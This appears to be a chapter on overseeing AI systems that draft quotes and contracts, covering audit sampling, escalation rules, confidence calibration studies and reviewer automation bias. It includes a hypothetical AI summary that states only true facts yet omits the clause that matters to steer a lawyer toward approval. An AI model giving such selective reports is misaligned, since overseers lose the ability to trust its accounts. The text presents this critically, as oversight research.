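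### What an audit of 80 drafts can show

In a month of 20 working days, the seller releases 1,600 drafts. A 5% audit sample is 80 drafts, or four a day. Suppose the expert finds no errors in a month. The upper 95% bound is the error rate at which such a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

```
(1 - error rate)^80 = 0.05
error rate = 1 - 0.05^(1/80) = about 3.7%
```

So after a perfect audit, nearly 60 of the month's drafts could still be wrong.

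Rare errors are harder to find. If a mistake occurs in 0.5% of outputs, the seller releases about eight drafts with it each month. The chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.995^80, or 33%, so the audit will miss the mistake in about two months out of three.

The seller's actual error rate on this path is 2.5%, or 40 wrong drafts a month. The audit will find two of them on average, but in about 13% of months it will find none. A manager who sees an audit with no errors after one with three may think the AI has improved, even though its error rate is the same.

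Two errors in 80 leave an upper bound of about 7.7% on the error rate, so one month's audit can't show that the path meets a 5% tolerance. Six months of audits would provide 480 judgments, close to the roughly 500 the seller would need for calibration before release at this error rate. But the seller can combine the months only if the AI, the checks and the mix of drafts stayed much the same.

### Auditing expensive categories more heavily

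A uniform 5% sample consists mostly of the most common drafts. Suppose the 1,600 released drafts are 1,500 quotes and 100 contracts that use an approved fallback clause. The sample will contain about 75 quotes and five contracts. If all five contracts are right, as many as 44 of the 100 could still be wrong at 95% confidence. If the 80 audits are instead split evenly and the 40 sampled contracts contain no errors, that bound falls to five. For quotes, the upper bound on the error rate when the sample contains no errors rises from about 4% to about 7%, because 40 are audited instead of 75.

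Whether that is a good trade depends on what the errors cost. Suppose a wrong quote costs $600 on average and a wrong contract $9,000. The seller wants the most precise estimate of its total loss. For each category, the estimate is the number of outputs × the loss per error × the measured error rate, and its variance is:

```
(outputs × loss per error)^2
    × error rate × (1 - error rate) / number of audits
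```

An extra audit reduces this variance by roughly the same expression with the number of audits squared. The best split is the one at which an extra audit would help equally in either category, since otherwise the seller could gain by moving an audit from one to the other. That makes the number of audits proportional to:

```
outputs × loss per error × square root of [error rate × (1 - error rate)]
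```

If the seller has no reason to expect different error rates, it can ignore the square root at first. Quotes then get a weight of 1,500 × $600 = $900,000, and contracts get 100 × $9,000 = $900,000. The weights are equal, so the seller should audit 40 of each, even though there are 15 times as many quotes.

The results then need reweighting, because each audited quote represents 37.5 released quotes and each audited contract represents only 2.5 contracts. If the expert finds one wrong quote and four wrong contracts, the audit's raw error rate is five in 80, or 6.25%, which differs from the error rate of the path.

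| Category | Released | Errors in 40 audits | Estimated wrong drafts | Estimated loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotes | 1,500 | 1 | 37.5 | $22,500 |
| Contracts | 100 | 4 | 10 | $90,000 |
| Total | 1,600 | 5 | 47.5 | $112,500 |

The reweighted error rate is 47.5 in 1,600, or 3.0%. Contracts account for about a fifth of the errors but four-fifths of the loss, so the seller should fix them first. These estimates are rough because the sample contains so few errors.

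The same reasoning applies to testing the verifier. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A representative sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak instead proposes testing equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items and reweighting the results.

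### Rules for changing a path

At Meta, an AI code source is a set of standing instructions for one kind of change. To qualify, a source must have gone the previous 60 days without causing a production incident, with few reversals and rejections, and must have produced a minimum number of changes in that time. Daily limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes, and Meta raises them for sources with good records. It can permanently block a source that has caused an incident.

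A period without incidents is stronger evidence of a low incident rate when more changes are released. Sixty days without an incident at 10 changes a day is 600 changes, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at 0.5%. At 2,000 changes a day, the bound is 0.0025%. Both bounds assume that somebody notices every incident.

The software seller could write similar rules for its own path:

| Decision | Trigger | Response |
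| --- | --- | --- |
| Widen | 60 days without a serious error, and enough audits for the category to meet its tolerance | Raise the daily limit for that category by one step |
| Narrow | Three or more errors in a week's 20 random audits | Halve the daily limit and escalate the affected category until someone finds the cause |
| Suspend | One serious error, a broken check, or audits more than a week late | Hold every draft that the same fault could affect |

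Jarmak also recommends widening the AI's authority one step at a time within a single class of action, and not counting evidence from one class towards another. Two good months on quotes would therefore not count as evidence that the AI should send contracts.

Late audits belong in the table because audits are easy to postpone. When an expert skips a week, nothing stops and the path appears to work as well as before. If the path closes when audits fall behind, the sales team has a reason to make sure they happen.

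The rule for narrowing is also slower than it looks. At an error rate of 2.5%, three errors in 20 audits would occur by chance in about one week in 77, so there would be few false alarms. But if the rate jumped to 10%, each week's audits would have only a 32% chance of triggering the rule. The rule would take about three weeks to trigger on average, and the seller would release some 120 wrong drafts in that time.

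The seller can react sooner if it also watches figures that cover every draft. These include the automation rate, the average discount, the share of drafts that pass on the first attempt and the mix of categories. They can show drift, a gradual change in the drafts or in how the system handles them, though they don't measure errors. If the automation rate rises from 80% to 95% overnight, the drafts may have improved, or a check may have stopped working. Someone should find out which before the next batch goes out.

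When the seller knows about a change in advance, it shouldn't wait for an audit to find the effects. Jarmak advises teams to keep a small set of completed tasks with known correct outcomes and rerun it whenever the model, prompt, tools or verifier changes. The team should run each task several times, because results vary, and test the old version under the same conditions. It should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. Jarmak suggests starting with five to ten tasks, but cites no evidence that such a set predicts reliability in real use.

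A test of ten tasks can reveal only gross failures. Even if the new version gets all ten right, the upper 95% bound on its error rate is about 26%. The seller could therefore reopen the path at a low daily limit and have an expert read 20 released drafts a day for a working week. If she finds no errors in those 100 drafts, the bound falls to about 3%, and the seller can return to its normal limit and four audits a day.

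A policy change needs different treatment because the AI may work exactly as before while the right answer changes. If the seller lowers its discount limit from 20% to 15%, a stored test quote at 18% should now fail. The seller has to update the test set, the checks, the AI's instructions and the expert's audit standard on the same day, or some drafts will be right by one standard and wrong by another. It also has to decide what to do about the 18% quotes that customers haven't yet accepted.

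## Can a system recognise an unusual case?

A fourth contract, worth $54,000 a year, reaches the software seller's checks. Its standard liability clause limits the seller's liability for "Losses" to twelve months' fees. But the customer's lawyer has changed the definition of "Losses" on page two to mean all damages and costs except those arising from unauthorised access to customer data. A standard data protection clause still requires the seller to compensate the customer for a data breach. That compensation no longer counts as Losses, so the cap doesn't apply and a $3 million breach could again cost the seller $3 million.

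The new definition looks good for the seller when read alone, because it seems to shorten the list of things the seller might have to pay for. A seller that releases any of its contracts without a lawyer's approval needs a way to notice this one.

### Why every clause can pass

The seller's rule table sends a contract to a lawyer if it contains unapproved wording, such as a new definition. The seller adds wording to its approved list whenever its lawyer accepts it. Suppose she accepted this definition last year in a contract where it did no harm, because the cap covered "all liability" and didn't mention Losses. The check now compares each clause with the list separately, finds matches for both the definition and the cap, and releases the contract.

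The lawyer approved each text as part of a particular contract, not in every combination. If a contract has 20 clauses with three approved versions of each, the seller can assemble about 3.5 billion different contracts (3^20), and the lawyer has read very few of them.

A check of the whole document has to follow the links between clauses. For liability, it would go like this:

1. Find the definition of every term that the cap uses, including any change to it in a schedule or order form.
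2. Put each definition into the cap in place of the term, and work out which losses the cap still limits.
3. List every promise elsewhere in the contract that could make the seller pay, such as data protection duties and service credits.
4. Confirm that each of those payments falls under the cap or an approved carve-out.

Ordinary software can do the first step if the contract follows the seller's template. The other steps require interpretation, so they need a lawyer or a language model. A safeguard that takes less work is to record which definitions accompanied the cap when the lawyer approved it, and to escalate any contract that pairs the cap with different definitions. That would stop the fourth contract even if no program could identify what was wrong with it.

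### How well models review contracts

Published tests often assess one clause at a time. *ContractEval* (2025), for example, tests 19 models on 41 categories of legal risk. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that a system would recognise the fourth contract as unusual, because each clause in that contract is acceptable by itself.

Models also miss a lot within a single clause. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which presents a language model for Japanese law, includes a test that gives a model a scenario and one clause from the other side, then asks it to list the risks for its client, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. A grader compares the answer with three to six points taken from official commentary. Anthropic's Opus covered 47.5% of the points, and the open models covered 17% to 27%. The grader was a version of Opus, which may have helped Opus a little. One of the open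 models scored 82.9% at drafting whole contracts from a list of terms but only 24% at review, so a seller can't assume that an AI that drafts well also reviews well.

A missing clause is harder to notice than a bad one, because a program that compares clauses with approved wording has nothing to compare. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) cites a US dispute over a casino project in which the contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) found that AI-written liability clauses typically lacked an exception for fraud, and that indemnities lacked the right to control the legal defence. A list of required clauses and elements can catch such omissions, but only if its writers anticipated them.

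Models are good at predicting what a contract usually contains. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid one clause in each of 119 recent contracts and had six models choose the right one from several options. They were right 87% of the time. Their accuracy was 93.6% when the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal default, so it must have been below 87% on the rest. The paper suggests that models combine expectations about standard text with information from the particular contract. Those expectations help with ordinary contracts, but they could lead a model to read the fourth contract's cap as covering data breaches because most caps do.

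*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) comes closer to the fourth contract. It includes 1,500 questions about terms that a contract defines for itself, each built from one definition and one place where the contract uses the term. The fourth contract also requires linking the cap to the data protection clause that creates the payment.

### Signals that a case is new

A system that can't follow every link may still detect that a contract is unfamiliar. The simplest signal is a feature that no rule covers. This signal stops the data-breach contract from the first day but not the fourth contract, whose features are new only in combination.

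A program can also measure how far a contract is from past cases. It converts the wording of each contract into a long list of numbers, so that similar contracts get similar lists, and escalates a contract that is far from all earlier ones. But the fourth contract differs from hundreds of signed ones by perhaps a dozen words in forty pages, so the program will rate it as close to them, and it may escalate a harmless order in an odd format. Searching for new combinations works better here, because a database query would show that no signed contract pairs this definition with this cap. The seller should search only for combinations of clauses that use each other's terms. Twenty clauses with three versions each form 1,710 pairs of versions, and treating every new pair as unusual would stop many ordinary contracts.

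Another signal is disagreement, either between several answers from the same model or between different models. Asking one model five times exposes answers it gives more or less at random, but not an error it makes every time, such as reading "Losses" in its everyday sense.

Different models also often make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it seems. All six models in *Generative Gap Filling* were right on 87 of the 119 contracts. If their errors had been independent, all six would have been right on about 52. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54. With an error rate of 13%, this means that when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.13 + 0.54 × 0.87), compared with 13% if their errors were independent.

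Missing or conflicting evidence is often easy to detect. A program can check that a contract includes every exhibit it refers to, and that two clauses don't state different caps. One question in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* depended on a redacted exhibit, so no model could have answered it reliably from the contract. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) proposes escalating such cases however confident the model is. The rule applies when the sources conflict, come from the wrong jurisdiction or lack the authority to settle the question. Sarker tested the framework only on synthetic decisions. The rule is sensible, but it wouldn't escalate the fourth contract, where nothing is missing and the definition and the cap are consistent.

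The remaining signal is the model's confidence score for its own answer. The score is easy to get, since the seller only has to request it, but it doesn't measure how unusual a case is. Suppose the seller's AI has converted prices between currencies hundreds of times but still gives a score of only 60% when an order uses two exchange rates. The question is familiar even though the answer is uncertain, so the seller can look up how often such answers were wrong and set a threshold.

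The AI may state 97% confidence that the fourth contract caps the seller's liability, because the clause looks like hundreds of others. The seller has no past results for contracts like this one to check the 97% against, and Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only for tasks like those in the pilot. A confidence threshold of 90% would escalate the currency conversion but release the contract.

### Stated confidence in clinical audits

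In September 2026, the AI data company Scale AI published a large test of stated confidence, *READY or Not*. It gave 16 AI systems the same 750 audits of patients' records. One audit asks whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system has to find the patient's normal level of creatinine (a waste product that builds up when kidneys fail), the time of the scan and the later test results. It also has to check whether the patient was already on dialysis and then apply the clinical standard.

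The system outputs "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous", with a confidence percentage. An indeterminate verdict can be the correct answer, so it isn't the same as a request for help.

The study qualifies a system for deployment in four steps:

1. It uses 375 of the cases to choose a confidence threshold. Audits at or above the threshold take effect, and the others go to a clinician. It picks the threshold that needs the least review while beating the reliability target by five percentage points.
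2. It freezes the threshold and applies it to the other 375 cases.
3. It calculates the reliability of the system and the clinicians together.
4. It qualifies the system if the lower 95% bound on that reliability reaches the target.

The calculation in the third step is a weighted average:

```
reliability = share released × success rate of released audits
            + share reviewed × success rate of review
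```

No clinicians took part in this test. The study assumed they would be right in 90% of the audits they received, so every result depends on that assumption.

At a target of 76%, 15 of the 16 systems qualified, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only by sending every audit to a clinician, so none of its audits were automated. GLM-5.2 failed because the lower bound of its estimate was 72.5%, though the estimate itself was 76.2% with 10.9% of its audits under review. Over a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

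Accuracy alone didn't show how much review a system would need. Without review, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the first 375 audits right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To meet the same target, though, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of audits and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

The target was also low. The study's figures imply that about 16% of the audits Sonnet 5 released were wrong. On the first 375 cases, every system got at least 16% of its audits wrong even in the half where its confidence was highest. Clinical audits are harder than ordinary quotes, but a seller who can tolerate only 5% errors couldn't rely on a signal that performed like this.

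The next table groups the final 375 cases by the verdict that the systems gave, and combines all 16 systems.

| Verdict given | Mean stated confidence | Correct | AUROC within the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.894 | 0.856 | 0.639 |
| No | 0.891 | 0.657 | 0.611 |
| Indeterminate: lack of data | 0.839 | 0.544 | 0.614 |
| Indeterminate: medically ambiguous | 0.797 | 0.336 | 0.668 |

The success rate falls by 52 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while confidence falls by less than ten points. When the systems called a case medically ambiguous, they were wrong two times out of three and still stated almost 80% confidence on average.

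AUROC, in the last column, measures how well confidence ranks answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Within each verdict, AUROC is between 0.61 and 0.67, so confidence carries some information beyond the verdict itself, but it would still rank about a third or more of right-wrong pairs wrongly.

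These ambiguous cases were rare (27 of the 750, by the reference answers), but they weren't strictly novel, because the designers had provided a verdict for them. A system reviewing a contract with an unforeseen combination of clauses has no such verdict to choose. Systems that remain this confident about cases with a verdict provided will probably not do better on cases without one.

### Why the share sent to review jumps

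Many of the systems used only a few confidence values. On the final 375 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro used four and GPT-5.4 mini used 33. A threshold can't separate audits with the same confidence, so either all of them go to review or none do.

Suppose the seller's AI states 100% confidence on 70 of the day's 100 drafts, 95% on 20 and 90% on 10. If the seller uses a confidence cutoff to choose which drafts to review, they can review none, 10, 30 or all 100. If reviewing 30 leaves slightly too many errors, the next option is to review all 100.

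In the study, as the reliability target rose from 71% to 76% and then 80%, the share of Opus 5's audits under review rose from 0.8% to 22.4% and then 37.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share went straight from 33.6% to 100%. Qwen 3.7 Plus was the best at ranking cases, with an AUROC of 0.711, but it needed 61.9% review at the 76% target because its nearest usable threshold produced 87.4% reliability. MiniMax M3, which was as accurate as Qwen without review on the first 375 cases, needed only 33.9%.

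A manager who raises a target by a few points can therefore double the specialists' work without warning. The seller can make these increases more gradual by ranking drafts that have the same confidence score by another measure, such as the size of the possible loss. Asking the AI for decimals would produce more distinct scores, but not necessarily a better ranking.

### Choosing between an AI and a person

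*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a system could tell when a person is more likely than an AI to be right. The test used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, on subjects such as factual accuracy, bias and whether an AI agent was acting deceptively. Three people answered each question without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

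The people were right on 62.5% of the questions and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Out of every 1,000 questions, there were 127 that only the people got right and 155 that only Sonnet got right. A perfect router, which picked a correct answer whenever there was one, would have scored 78.0%. Compared with using Sonnet alone, a router that always took the human answer when the two disagreed would have gained 127 correct answers and lost 155.

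The real routers got almost none of the possible gain. They used the model's stated confidence, the consistency of five repeated answers and related measures, with several ways of rescaling the scores. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, signal, rescaling and human–AI pair. For each combination, they chose the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which biases the results in the routers' favour. Even so, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of using the better of the human and the AI for every question.

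Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, a little better than in the clinical audits. That wasn't enough, because a router has to predict both whether the AI is wrong and whether the person will do better. A confident wrong answer may never reach a person. Rescaling made the confidence figures more accurate on average, but didn't necessarily make them better at picking out errors. The researchers also trained routers on the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, but none consistently beat the better single source.

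They then tried routing by subject. A language model read each question and followed written rules about what people do better, such as recognising emotional manipulation. On average, this routing scored about one point below the AI alone, which could be due to chance. The rules helped with detecting lies by AI models but hurt on questions about cultures around the world. The rules came from an earlier study of other tasks, so a company should be careful about borrowing another company's list of cases that need a person.

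The people in this study were paid online raters, not specialists, and none of the questions came from contract review. A commercial lawyer may outperform an AI on liability clauses by a much wider margin, which would make routing easier. If the seller knows in advance that a specialist is that much better at a category of work, it can send her the whole category without using a confidence score.

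### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Escalating a whole category by default has the best support. *READY or Not* tested a rule that sent every indeterminate verdict and all low-confidence "yes" and "no" verdicts to review. Averaged over all systems and targets, the rule sent 48.9% of audits to review, compared with 53.0% for the confidence threshold alone, although the researchers had expected it to waste clinicians' time. It did well because indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the others. However, the rule would still escalate all indeterminate verdicts if the systems became better at those cases.

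The equivalent rule for the seller is to send a contract to the lawyer whenever the liability cap uses a definition that differs from the template, even if that definition is on the approved list. This sends the fourth contract to the lawyer without anyone having to recognise it as dangerous. But the seller can write such a rule only for links it knows about, and the next harmful combination may involve the termination clause.

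A second model is more promising if it gets a different task. If it is only asked whether the contract is acceptable, it mostly repeats the first model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between those of people and a model. The seller could instead give the second model the whole contract and a scenario in which hackers steal the customer's data and the customer loses $3 million. The model would calculate what the seller owes and cite every clause it used, and a program would compare the amount with the cap. To answer, the model has to connect the definition, the cap and the data protection clause, and a lawyer can check its citations quickly. None of these studies measured how often such a question exposes an error that an ordinary review misses. Until the seller has measured this, the check should only add escalations,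 never cancel them.

Letting people request a review takes little effort, and they may know things that aren't in the contract. A salesperson may remember that the customer had a data breach last year. But salespeople earn commission on closed deals, and a review delays closing. Customers will question an excessive price or a missing service promise, but a customer whose lawyer rewrote the definition of Losses has no reason to mention it. None of the studies tested review on request, so the seller should treat it as an extra source of warnings and not rely on it.

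The seller can test these safeguards by planting unusual cases. *Better Call CLAUSE* does this by inserting ten types of discrepancy into contracts, including contradictions within the text and conflicts with the law. *XLaw-JP-27B* planted 26 kinds of one-sided problem, such as uncapped liability for one side, in 322 sound clauses, although it used them to train its model rather than to test it. The seller could copy standard contracts it has already signed, have a lawyer change one definition or delete one protection in each copy, and run the copies through the normal checks with delivery to the customer switched off.

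The seller can test how the checks handle rare cases by planting examples. If contracts like the fourth one make up one draft in 500, the seller would wait 295 working days for 59 natural examples, whereas a lawyer can write 59 in a few days. If the checks stop all of them, the seller can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of cases like these. At 25,000 drafts a year, 50 would be of this kind, and a 5% miss rate would still let two or three through. Even a perfect score is therefore not enough to justify releasing contracts with changed definitions. After a poor score, the seller would know to repair the path before a customer finds the gap.

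The unmodified contracts should go through the same test, since otherwise a system that escalated everything would get a perfect score. Someone who didn't build the checks should choose the changes, because builders tend to plant problems they have already thought of.

A second lawyer should also confirm that each planted change has the effect the first lawyer intended. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* reports a review of 27 answer keys, which may not have been typical. Fourteen were invalid or lacked enough support in the source, including six of the nine from contracts. One of those keys listed rights to user guides and technical manuals as not granted, although the contract expressly granted rights to "Documentation". If a later audit sample contains a kind of mistake that nobody planted, the lawyers can add examples of it to the next test.

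## Do specialists catch the errors sent to them?

A lawyer who receives a contract flagged as unusual still has to find the problem and decide what to do about it. Many companies depend on this kind of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

Suppose the software seller's specialists catch six of the eight wrong drafts among the 20 they receive each day. The other two go out with a specialist's approval, so 10% of the escalated drafts are still wrong, compared with 2.5% of the 80 that nobody read. The specialists would have to catch about 94% of the errors to bring the escalated drafts' error rate down to 2.5%.

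Review can remove many errors. According to *For the record*, a survey of software that drafts clinical notes, human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But qualified people miss even errors that look easy to catch. Naito describes a court filing that cited non-existent cases. The lawyer who filed it didn't notice, and neither did the trial court, which relied on the cases in an order that an appeal court later vacated.

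### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't flag. The seller's lawyer could make both errors in one contract by accepting the AI's wrong claim that a data-breach clause is harmless and overlooking a changed definition on page two because the AI flagged only the clause.

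A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores appear to cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with planted errors was probably larger.

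Experienced specialists catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The correct suggestions may have helped the readers, so these drops may overstate how much the wrong suggestions hurt accuracy compared with working alone.

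Other research has found less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did work that resembled their jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a hospital trial in which some specialists received referral material from a chatbot. A classifier could hardly tell their notes from other specialists' notes. That is good evidence that they didn't copy the material wholesale, but the trial didn't include planted errors to test whether they would catch them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

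None of these studies involved contracts. An escalated contract also comes with a warning that something is wrong, which the physicians and radiologists didn't get. The warning should help the lawyer with the clause it concerns, but it could draw her attention away from the rest of the document.

### When errors are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

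Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people looking for rare targets were just as able to tell a target from a non-target, but became much less willing to report one. Signal detection theory separates these two things. A reviewer's sensitivity, d′, is how well she can tell wrong drafts from good ones, and her criterion, c, is how much evidence she needs before she objects:

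```
share of wrong drafts she flags = Φ(d′/2 − c)
share of good drafts she flags  = Φ(−d′/2 − c)
```

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lawyer with a d′ of 2.56 and a criterion of 0 flags 90% of wrong drafts and 10% of good ones. If months of good drafts raise her criterion to 1, she flags only 61% of wrong drafts and 1% of good ones. She can still tell wrong drafts from good ones as well as before, and the salespeople are happier because she rarely stops a good deal.

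In the combined studies, the criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the figure. The shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. It was greater when people learned after each search whether they had been right. Lawyers seldom get that feedback, so the shift may be smaller in contract review. In all of these studies, people searched images rather than read text.

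If the effect carries over to contracts, it should be worse in audits than in escalations. Eight of the seller's 20 escalated drafts are wrong, so the lawyer has reason to expect errors. Only 2.5% of the released drafts are wrong, which is within the 2% to 5% range used in most of the experiments. An expert who audits released drafts, or a lawyer who has to read every draft, would therefore be most likely to stop looking for errors.

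A particular kind of error can be rare even in a queue full of other errors. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If a changed definition makes the liability cap ineffective in one of every 500 drafts, that error is almost as rare. The lawyer may miss it even if they are good at spotting excessive discounts and late payment terms.

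### Attention over a long queue

Approval fatigue means that reviewers give each request less thought as requests pile up. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, but it offers no measurements. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted more than 90% of permission requests, which is consistent with the warning but could also mean that most requests were harmless.

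There is little direct evidence. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Jarmak cites a study of pathologists' work in which time pressure made automation-bias errors more severe but no more frequent. This is a problem for the seller, whose lawyers are busiest at the end of the quarter, when customers ask for the most unusual terms.

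The seller can't tell from these results how many contracts a lawyer can review in a day before she starts to miss errors. It could find out by planting errors at random positions in the queue and comparing the share she catches in the first and last hours.

### An evidence packet for the data-breach contract

A good packet lets the lawyer quickly check what matters. The next table shows one for the $60,000 contract to which the customer's lawyer added a sentence about data breaches. The wording and the precedents are invented.

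| Part | What the lawyer sees |
| --- | --- |
| Exact clause and location | Clause 14.3, page 11, added by the customer: "The limit in clause 11.2 does not apply to losses from a breach of Customer data." |
| Approved wording | Clause 11.2, page 9, unchanged: "The Supplier's total liability is limited to twelve months' fees." The approved template has no clause 14.3. |
| Rule broken | The seller refuses unlimited liability but allows a carve-out for confidentiality. The sentence breaks the rule unless that carve-out covers data breaches. |
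| Exposure | With the cap, $60,000. Without it, no upper limit. A breach costing $3 million (an assumption, not a forecast) would equal fifty years' fees. |
| Precedents and outcomes | The search covered every signed and refused contract since 2023. None removed the cap for data breaches. Three customers asked for a higher general cap. The seller agreed to 18 months' fees once and 24 months' once, with no claims so far. The third customer rejected 24 months and left. |
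| Not established | Whether a data breach counts as a breach of confidentiality in this contract, how much personal data the customer will store, and whether the seller's insurance would pay |
| Options | Strike the sentence, offer a separate cap for data breaches, or accept the sentence |
| Who may decide | Commercial lawyer for a cap up to 36 months' fees ($180,000). General counsel for anything higher, including any reading that allows the sentence. |

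The exact clause comes first because everything else in the packet depends on it, and the page number lets the lawyer find the surrounding text. The approved wording beside the clause shows what the customer changed and, in this contract, that the main cap is intact.

The packet gives both readings of the rule because choosing between them is the lawyer's job. She can use the exposure to decide how much time to spend on the question. The packet labels the $3 million as an assumption so that she doesn't treat it as an estimate for this customer. It should also give the outcome of each precedent, because an approved contract that later led to a claim is a reason for caution.

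The list of what the system couldn't establish may be the most useful part, because without it a lawyer could reasonably assume that somebody had checked the insurance. The options include a compromise because offering only approval or refusal could lose a deal the seller could have saved. The last row keeps the contract from going out on the approval of somebody without the authority to give it.

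AWS warns that showing reviewers only the proposed action turns review into a formality. Jarmak says the packet should include the system's recommendation and the reason the system can't decide. The packet above leaves out the recommendation.

### A true summary can mislead

The seller's AI could have sent the lawyer this instead:

> I recommend approval. The contract keeps the standard liability cap of twelve months' fees and adds the customer's data protection terms. Two of the three customers who asked for changes to the cap since 2023 got them.

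The two factual sentences are true, but a lawyer in a hurry would probably approve the contract.

The AI-generated document opens with a recommendation, so the lawyer reads the rest as support for a decision. The radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions they saw, even with the mammograms in front of them. AI reviewers have a similar weakness. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections.

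The summary also omits the one sentence that matters. Naito points out that a summary can reverse its source's meaning even when every statement in it comes from the source. *For the record* suggests that omissions may be hard for people to spot because there is nothing on the page to correct. However, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

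A second AI is a poor safeguard against omissions. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a planted error, and measured how often they scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give 50%. Eight judge designs scored it lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Asking the model to list the facts in the original conversation and then look for each one in the note worked better. The best version detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6.2% of sound notes. The seller could similarly have a program list every clause that mentions liability and confirm that the packet includes each one. The lawyer would still need the contract itself, because even the best version missed most of the notes with omissions.

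The precedents are also misleading, because both earlier customers got a higher cap, while this one wants no cap for data breaches. To prevent selective use of precedents, the seller can set the search rule in advance and have the program report every match, including refusals and lost deals.

### Quotations, first judgments and second reviewers

Generated explanations are often added to packets, but they can increase over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments on when explanations help. As Jarmak summarises them, people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and they check more when checking takes little effort or the stakes are high. This suggests that quotations are better to include in packets than explanations, although the experiments didn't compare the two in contract review. A lawyer can compare a quoted clause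 with page 11 in seconds, but to check a paragraph arguing that the clause is harmless, she has to do the legal analysis herself.

Another option is to ask reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of measure, called cognitive forcing, with 199 participants. Jarmak reports that it reduced over-reliance where explanations hadn't, but didn't eliminate it. The most effective versions were the least popular, and they mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. An earlier trial of cognitive forcing with medical students did not reduce diagnostic errors, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026).

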